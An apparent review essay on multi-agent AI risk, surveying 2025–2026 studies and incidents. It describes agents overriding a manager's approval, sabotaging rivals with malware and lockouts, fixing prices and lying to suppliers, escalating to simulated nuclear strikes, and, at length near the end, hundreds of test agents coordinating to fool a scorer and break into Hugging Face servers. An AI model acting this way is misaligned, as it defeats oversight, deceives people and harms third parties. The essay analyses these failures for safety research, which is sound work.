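A group of agents can be unsafe even if each one is safe on its own, just as eight people who each weigh far less than a lift's limit can overload it together. Some properties do carry over from the members to the group. If no agent knows any part of a password or can find it out, the group can't leak it. But if one agent knows the first half and another knows the second, they could let an intruder in together, even though neither could alone.

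A group of agents may fail to find the right answer even when a single agent with the same facts would find it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. No agent had any reason to mislead the others. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models did so in 17–36%.

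Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to accept correction, including being switched off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, 2026) prove that agents that are each corrigible alone can become incorrigible together. They start from an earlier model in which an agent, unsure how good an action is, can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or forbid the action. Waiting is useful because the person will probably stop a bad action, but an agent that is too confident, or that thinks the person is too unreliable, prefers not to wait.

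In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. Each expects its own campaign to make a profit of 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 40% of what the first would make alone plus 60% of what the second would make alone. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes errs, so she would approve a campaign worth 1 about 73% of the time and one worth −1 about 27% of the time. The table shows the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

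| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. The same is true of agent 2, so both are corrigible by the definition Agrawal and colleagues use. But suppose both campaigns are still possible and both agents are waiting:

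1. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from launching, because the manager might choose to run only campaign 2, which it thinks is a bad one. It launches.
2. Agent 2 now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too.
3. Agent 1 expects −0.10 if it sticks to its launch and −0.18 if it goes back to waiting, so it doesn't go back.

Both agents have overridden the manager, and by its own estimate each is worse off than if both had waited.

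The result depends on the assumptions that the agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs but don't revise their own. But an agent that learned of its colleague's pessimism might reasonably become less sure of its campaign. The margin is also thin, because with these numbers an agent facing the manager alone will wait if it expects a profit between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.48 is just inside that range.

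Corrigibility does carry over if the profit from both actions is exactly the sum of the two separate profits. The other agent's contribution then adds the same amount to all three of an agent's options, so it can't change which one is best. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" and say that incorrigible groups appeared under many other ways of combining profits. But a small departure from the sum affects only agents whose expected profit is near the limit of the range in which they wait. If running both campaigns added a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would stop waiting once the other launched, because 0.55 is outside that range. An agent that expected 0.1 would still wait.

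These agents wait only when they calculate that waiting is better. An agent with a firm rule to wait for approval would wait whatever the other agents did, but its principal might be worse off as a result. In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the danger with two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is the better choice for a system that thinks the other is at least one-third likely to wait. But if the other system acts, a country whose system always waits gets 2 instead of 3, and its government might remove the rule.

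### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same twelve tasks to a single agent and to organisations of agents built from the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1. Ten tasks called for a consultant's proposal and were based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. In one, the agents had to propose how a regional bank could grow its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks called for software, one program to recommend news articles, where false stories tended to attract more views, and another to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down.

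A language model scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The organisations did better on business goals, while the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Part of that lead came from single agents that refused the job, which earned them a perfect ethics score, but the lead was still 2.27 points without the refusals. In a blind test of 74 proposals, people gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

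Shen and colleagues read the agents' exchanges and found two likely causes. Managers split up the work, and agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles did object, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agents willing to go along shaped the proposal. An organisation can therefore complete a job that several of its agents would have refused if working alone.

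The scores measure how closely a system follows one company's principles. The gap didn't appear in every model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups. Organisations of GPT-5-mini did worse at business than a single agent, partly because the agents couldn't reliably format their emails.

Four of the same researchers followed this up in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers on a version of the sepsis task. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients within budget. Since 28 of the 100 had sepsis, staying within budget meant missing at least half of the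 cases. No program could meet both goals, so the task measured which one the agents would sacrifice.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so an operator couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's or from the team's behaviour on a different task.

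Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away any harm they found. Reviewing each other's work and talking in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy, which didn't involve retraining the model, combined a written safety specification with a safety lead. The manager made one programmer the lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The specification helped by nudging the agents towards more cautious decisions.

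### Agents with conflicting orders, and a swarm of bug hunters

Shen and Srinivasan gave their agents a common goal. Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions conflicted, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials with each model.

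All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then gave up their assignments. This protected the shared program, but two of the three assignments went undone.

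In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested whether cooperation makes agents better at finding security flaws in software. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to search 15 open-source projects, review each other's findings and submit them to another agent for a final decision. For comparison, it assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code. Using Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

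Most of that difference isn't evidence that cooperation helps. The swarm processed about 27 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), while the independent agents processed 6.5 million. The swarm could also look anywhere, and about half of its flaws were outside the sections that the independent agents had to search. Within those sections, the two methods found flaws at a similar cost. But they found only 12 flaws in common, so a tester who ran only the independent agents would have had a poor idea of what the swarm could find.

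### Are the agents themselves to blame?

Someone who expects single-agent alignment to be enough can say that these groups failed because their members were flawed and that better training of each agent would remove the failures. The experiments can't rule this out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of the studies it cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

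This explanation fits the fight over the Python program well. An agent that writes malware to defeat a colleague is behaving badly, and a better one would stop and ask a person which language to use. The explanation also fits a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena, in which Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to business training and to training that taught the models to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Changing the training of individual models was enough to fix the problem, though the company also lost whatever protection the second kind of training gave.

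Shen and colleagues' results partly support the explanation. When they switched from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between organisations and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and almost vanished on the sepsis task. On the news task, the single agent and the organisation became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. The improvement didn't last, as Srinivasan and colleagues found much larger sepsis gaps in later models.

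The sepsis teams' failures are also harder to train away. An agent that stays within its assigned task is usually doing what its developers want, and one that rewrites other people's work whenever it sees a problem could be dangerous in other settings. Training agents more strongly to stay within bounds would probably make the diffusion of responsibility worse, but training them to take more initiative could make a single agent less safe.

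*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a study of emails between agents that trade with one another, gives another reason not to blame only a few bad agents. After receiving a misaligned email, an agent had 1.42 times its own usual odds of sending one, so an agent that would otherwise do so 10% of the time would do so about 14% of the time. Because this compares each agent with itself, some agents being worse than others can't explain the increase. It is only an association, though, and a well-trained agent might not respond to a misaligned email by sending one.

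Khan's post helps sort these cases because he assumes that researchers have solved single-agent alignment and asks which problems remain. He compares releasing an AI system to sending a well-behaved child to school, where good behaviour is harder to maintain in a class of 30 than in a class of one. He says other agents make some existing problems harder. Developers have to test a system against other agents' behaviour as well as unusual situations, and may have to interpret messages in codes the agents invented. Researchers on single systems already work on versions of both problems.

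He also lists two new problems. One is that an agent may learn bad habits by copying successful neighbours. For example, a nearly aligned agent might imitate a rival that produces more energy by damaging the environment. The rival might then copy the agent, and both would drift without anybody retraining them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they similarly cited what their peers were doing. But the agent in Khan's example is only nearly aligned. A fully aligned agent that could recognise the damage wouldn't copy it, so better single-agent training might well solve this problem.

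Khan's other new problem is that agents' interests partly conflict, and better training is a much less convincing answer to this one. He points out that human supervisors will find it harder to say what an agent should do in these cases. A supervisor who reads only one side of a failed negotiation, for instance, may not be able to tell whether the agent was right to hold out.

Anthropic's pricing experiment shows how loyal agents can cause harm. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an agent can follow its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful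 collective behaviour. Each pricing agent did what its seller wanted, but no agent served the customers, who would have been harmed. Making the agents more loyal to the sellers would only have made them collude more effectively.

A defender of single-agent alignment could reply that a properly aligned agent would also care about customers and obey competition law. If every agent did, the cartel might never form, just as both haulage firms would earn €300 if their agents cared enough about each other's firm. But developers would have to decide whose interests count and by how much, which is the problem of multi-principal alignment. They would also have to persuade companies to use such agents while competitors used more selfish ones.

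## Whether more capable AI systems cooperate better

Hammond and colleagues expect greater capability to reduce only one of their failure modes, miscoordination. Agents that share a goal all lose by miscoordinating, so better communication and better predictions of one another should bring them closer to what people want. In conflict and collusion, the agents' own goals differ from the outcome people want, so more capable agents may do more damage. A more capable haulage agent, for example, would find and book spare unloading slots sooner. If greater capability alone made groups of agents safer, even if developers never agreed on whose interests an agent should serve, the case for putting off multi-agent safety work would be much stronger.

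Hammond and colleagues offered this as an expectation. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the part about miscoordination fairly well. They don't show that conflict and collusion steadily get worse as models improve, or that better models eliminate them.

### Building a game together

Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and each could propose changes to merge into the game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the proposals often clashed and the agents abandoned them. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but closed few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, was the only one whose agents merged most of their work while also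 sharing files.

None of the swarms produced a good game, so the newer models had become better at dividing up the work but not much better at making games. Staying out of each other's files helps agents avoid clashes when the parts are separate, but it helps less when one agent's combat rules depend on another agent's map.

Newer models were also better at working out which sources to believe. In another Anthropic test, an agent made choices, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might lie, but it could catch contradictions because the reports overlapped. As the rate of lying rose, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

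Greater capability may help less with miscoordination that arises because agents are similar. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, because copies of a model in the same position tend to make the same choice.

All of these agents were copies of one Claude model, whereas deployed agents will often meet agents built on other models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 textbook games against themselves, each other and simple fixed strategies. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, and no developer's models did systematically better. This is mildly reassuring about interactions between different models, but it is poor evidence that capability helps, since small and large models scored so similarly. *Draining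 the Energy Commons* also cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even though coordinating required no sacrifice.

### Fisheries and free-riders

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. Five copies of one model share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The agents succeed if their total harvest is no more than the resource can replace by the next month (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025).

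Suppose five agents share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish they leave each month double, up to that limit. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, 40 tonnes remain, which grow to 80. If each takes 12 again, the stock recovers only to 40 tonnes, and the agents empty the lake in the third month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the resource going in only 54% of cases. Larger closed models survived more often, according to *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the collapses to agents that failed to foresee the long-term effects of their harvests. Better models should make that mistake less often, so capability reduces conflict in this test. The patient skippers described earlier can also sustain cooperation,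 but only if they realise that overfishing will reduce their later catches.

Public goods games have produced the opposite result. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and every coin put into a shared pot grows to 1.6 coins, which all four split equally. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 16 coins, but a player who keeps her coins while the other three give theirs ends with 22. Some versions let players pay to punish free-riders, but each player would rather leave the punishing to somebody else.

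*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often failed to sustain cooperation in such games, while ordinary language models were more successful. The reasoning models free-rode more and avoided giving up some of their own payoff to punish others, which lowered both their own payoffs and the group's. Perhaps each agent correctly calculated that it would not benefit from punishing others, and all of them did worse because they all made the same calculation.

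Reasoning can also help agents cooperate. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) changes GovSim so that the agents write the fishery's rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. Some versions of the lake can't feed all five agents. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but voted those rules down. Extended reasoning partly fixed this, as did starting with a reserve of resources.

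These results could be consistent if reasoning makes agents more sensitive to incentives. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that reasoning models are better at distinguishing dilemmas that look alike but have different payoffs. Such models would cooperate more where cooperation benefits the individual agent and less where it doesn't, so improving their reasoning would not remove the need for good rules.

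Better memory can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a model could see. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated about 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% of the time when it saw 80. Two Llama models and a Gemma model stayed at about 100% throughout. The GPT-OSS figures varied a lot between runs, but far too little to explain the drop.

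### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Affonso's study also gives the clearest comparison of cooperation across model generations. The table shows how often models of similar size cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Models, oldest first | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
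| Four larger Anthropic models | 69.0–71.5% |

OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation and Google's cooperated more, although both companies' models became more capable. Size matters too, since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. But Affonso found that which company developed a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. People playing a single round cooperate about 37% of the time on average, near the middle of the models' range.

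Affonso warns that a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By his own figures, the new model would defect only about twice as often, in roughly 94% of rounds instead of 50%. That would still be a big change for a company that had relied on the older model's behaviour.

The average rates also don't show when the models defect. The models knew the games lasted ten rounds, and nobody could punish a defection in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time at first and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth round, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10–20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro may have understood the game better, and if so, that understanding made it less trustworthy at the end. Affonso can't rule out that the Claude models didn't apply the same logic.

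### Simulated nuclear crises

The five models that escalated in Rivera and colleagues' 2024 war simulations were weak by current standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later study by Xu and colleagues (2025) of 12 newer models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Stronger reasoning didn't reduce the danger, and some models disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

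Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. Both actions took effect at once. Occasionally, the simulation replaced one with a more aggressive action and told only the side that had made the choice.

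The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

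Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of all choices. But every game ended with a winner, and a model trying to win has less reason to concede than a leader who mainly wants to survive.

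*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions instead of having them play out a whole crisis. International relations experts wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7).

These rates look far lower than Payne's, but the results may be closer than they seem. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model chose a nuclear option on 15% of turns, independently each time, it would choose one at least once in 93% of 16-turn games. Real choices aren't independent, but a fairly uncommon choice can still become almost certain to occur over a long exchange.

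These studies used different simulations, so they can't show whether models have become more or less aggressive over time, but they make it hard to argue that better reasoning has already removed the danger.

### How pricing programs learn not to compete

Collusion doesn't require much intelligence. Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple Q-learning programs in simulated markets could learn to charge more than competitive prices without communicating or being told to collude.

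Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €100. One station's program tries a margin of 8 cents, takes all the customers and earns €160 that day. The rival's program then cuts its margin to 2 cents, and the first program has to match it. Each station now earns €20 a day until margins recover. If that takes three days, the first station has earned €220 over four days instead of €400. After enough such episodes, both programs learn that price cuts lead to price wars and lower profits, so prices stay high. This works only if the programs can observe and respond to past prices, since otherwise a cut would not reduce later profits.

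Judging by the German petrol stations, this can probably happen outside a simulation. Their software used past prices, information about competitors and the weather. Where two stations competed, Assad and colleagues found the 28% rise in margins only when both had adopted the software. If the software had raised margins merely by predicting demand better, they should also have risen when one station adopted it alone. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted the software, and had no direct evidence of what the programs were doing.

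Language models can reach a similar result much faster, because they have already learned about price wars in training. In the Anthropic pricing experiment described earlier, one agent with a private channel wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Anthropic also counts price-matching by agents without a private channel as collusion. But in the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competing sellers with equal costs should also end up matching prices, roughly at cost. Anthropic doesn't say how far above cost the agents' matched prices were.

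### Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives a model a simulated vending machine business and scores it by how much money it makes. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing businesses. According to Claude World, an unofficial site, the model is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. The site reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, into a price-fixing cartel. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that other distributors had quoted much lower prices.

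Opus 4.6 was also the most cooperative model in Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma games. A cartel is a form of cooperation, so training a model to cooperate more could lead it to harm customers more, unless it also learns when not to cooperate.

Anderson's claim that such behaviour disappeared after Anthropic changed the training for Opus 4.8 is slightly too strong. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still formed price cartels, though less than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking that it had seen in those models.

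In its announcement of Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that the model's rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, were substantially lower than Opus 4.7's and similar to Mythos Preview's. But Mythos Preview was among the models that Andon Labs had found deceiving others. A model can therefore do well on Anthropic's general alignment tests and still behave dishonestly when competing for money.

Opus 4.8 also did much worse at business than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 then set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. The improvement in honesty lasted only one Opus release. Many things change between releases, so this sequence doesn't prove that honesty reduced Opus 4.8's profits. If honesty did reduce them, companies that choose agents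 by their earnings will tend to choose the dishonest ones.

### Results from repeated tests

The table compares tests that researchers ran on successive versions of the same developer's models.

| Test | Closest failure mode | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Building a game, Claude models | Miscoordination | They merged much more of their work |
| Agents with conflicting orders, Claude models | Conflict | Many more runs ended in a truce |
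| Prisoner's Dilemma, small OpenAI models | Conflict | They cooperated less |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Google's Flash models | Conflict | They cooperated more |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, larger Anthropic models | Conflict | Almost no change |
| Vending-Bench tests, Claude Opus models | Collusion, and lying to suppliers | Fewer cartels and no deception with Opus 4.8, then deception again with Opus 5 |

The trend is most consistent for miscoordination, although the evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models. There is no common trend for conflict or collusion.

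The most encouraging result came from the fight over the Python program, in which the agents had conflicting orders. But that fight was partly a misunderstanding. Agents that are better at guessing what others have been told will clear up such misunderstandings, just as they will get better at other kinds of coordination. The haulage agents still book too many slots even though they understand each other perfectly.

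Even here, greater capability had a drawback. Anthropic notes that more capable models can use force more quickly. If one of them had locked out an agent that ran a hospital's booking system, a truce an hour later might have come too late to prevent harm.

There is therefore a reasonable case for leaving much of the work on miscoordination until models improve. The case is weaker for conflict and collusion, because a more capable version could behave better or worse. The differences between developers suggest that training can change these tendencies, but someone has to decide what to train for and test each new version.

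### Do these games predict how agents will behave?

There is little reason to dismiss these experiments as mere games. Market simulations predicted a real effect in at least one case. Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to keep prices high, and margins at the petrol stations rose in a way that fits the same mechanism. Anthropic based its test of conflicting orders on behaviour it had seen in actual use.

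Predicting how often a particular model will misbehave is much harder, because small changes in the setting can reverse the result. In Payne's simulations without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and never won. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. A tester who ran only the simulations without a deadline would have called it the most restrained of the three models. The simulations with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

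Chance also affects the answers. When Jensen and colleagues gave a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about threats to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised that rate for three models. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options and varying the countries involved.

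Most of the groups also differed from those that will meet in practice. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* points out that GovSim uses five copies of one model with identical rights, so it doesn't test what happens when one agent can take everything the others leave. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior than its copies did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. That variety might prevent agents from all making the same mistake at once, but could also make agreement harder.

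*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* calls for standard cooperation benchmarks, like those for safety and capability, to make it easier to see when an update changes a model's behaviour. But a fixed benchmark without deadlines would have missed the change in GPT-5.2. A company choosing a purchasing agent would probably learn more by simulating its own deadlines, contracts and suppliers many times, and repeating the simulations whenever the model changes.

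## What the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Simulations can't show how often agents will do harm outside the laboratory, but there are now a few real incidents to compare them with. Between November 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed one that involved several agents and real targets. Hackers ran the agents in Anthropic's case, while OpenAI and AISI were testing how well their agents could hack. The involvement of several agents doesn't by itself make an incident a multi-agent risk, so it matters what their interaction added.

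### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened after six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. In outline:

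1. On 8 July, an agent decided that its task was impossible. It found a place where other agents could read its notes and asked them for help.
2. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.
3. The agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They believed that the scorer would read their records and reject flags obtained this way, so they began to look for ways to fool it.
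4. Some of them thought they might find clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, which it had found on the public internet.
5. On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and hundreds of others joined in.
6. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

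About 1,200 agents used the message board in those days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag.

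All the agents had the same principal, OpenAI. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI wanted them to work independently but they cooperated, so the case fits what Hammond and colleagues call collusion. There was also some miscoordination. Agents ignored requests to pause and overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead.

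### What the group added to the attack

The board let agents run some experiments that none could have run alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't find out how the scorer treated that answer. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered to submit anyway, after arranging for information about the scorer to reach the others. Other agents recruited volunteers, sometimes pressing them hard. One reluctant agent was told that its own score was already lost, but that what it could find out would help hundreds.

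The board also let work continue after the agent doing it had stopped. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent then handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why sharing matters. Suppose that 1,200 isolated agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a company's servers. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, and on average 1.2 agents get in. If the agents share a board, the chance of a first break-in is still about 70%, but the successful agent can tell the other 1,199. The company then faces hundreds of intruders instead of one or two. If the agents also pool their research, the first break-in becomes more likely.

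Good evidence suggests that many of these agents would have misbehaved even without contact with other agents. On 13 May, two months before the attack, an agent in training used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file it needed. In July, the agents that found the board were usually ones that had received an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The 1,200 were therefore a small and unusual minority of the agents OpenAI had launched. Anderson accepts that this may have made them easier to influence, since the board gave them excuses for what they were already doing.

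The agents' reasoning gives mixed evidence about how much they influenced one another. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. But when Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 as seeking to help the others. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail.

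Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% once one agent had shown that a break-in was possible. The agents may have been imitating each other, or each may have already been disposed to break in and lacked only the means. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving isolated agents the same technical information, without any sign that others were using it, and counting how many attacked. Outsiders can't do this with the model that mattered most, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

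The group occasionally restrained its members. One agent gained access to someone's email account and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea. At least one agent judged the whole attack malicious and stayed out of it. But no agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

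It is also unclear how much this cooperation achieved. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and that some of their coordination may have distracted them. One agent, working largely by itself, found the credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's systems. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, which ran to millions of tokens for many of the agents. They warn that its summaries may make the agents look better coordinated than they were. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

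### Switched-off safeguards and missed warnings

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests, including monitoring, to measure what the models could do. It says the protections on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, ordinary checks on each agent might have stopped the attack, which is some evidence for the view that single-agent methods are enough.

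The events before July make that reply less convincing. On 12 May, an agent in training left the first note to other agents, asking for a missing file. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents that were using a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and unintentionally erased the board. The managers in charge didn't know what the board had been for, and agents built another within two days of the rebuild. Staff had noticed separate signs of this activity, but nobody had asked what the agents were doing as a group.

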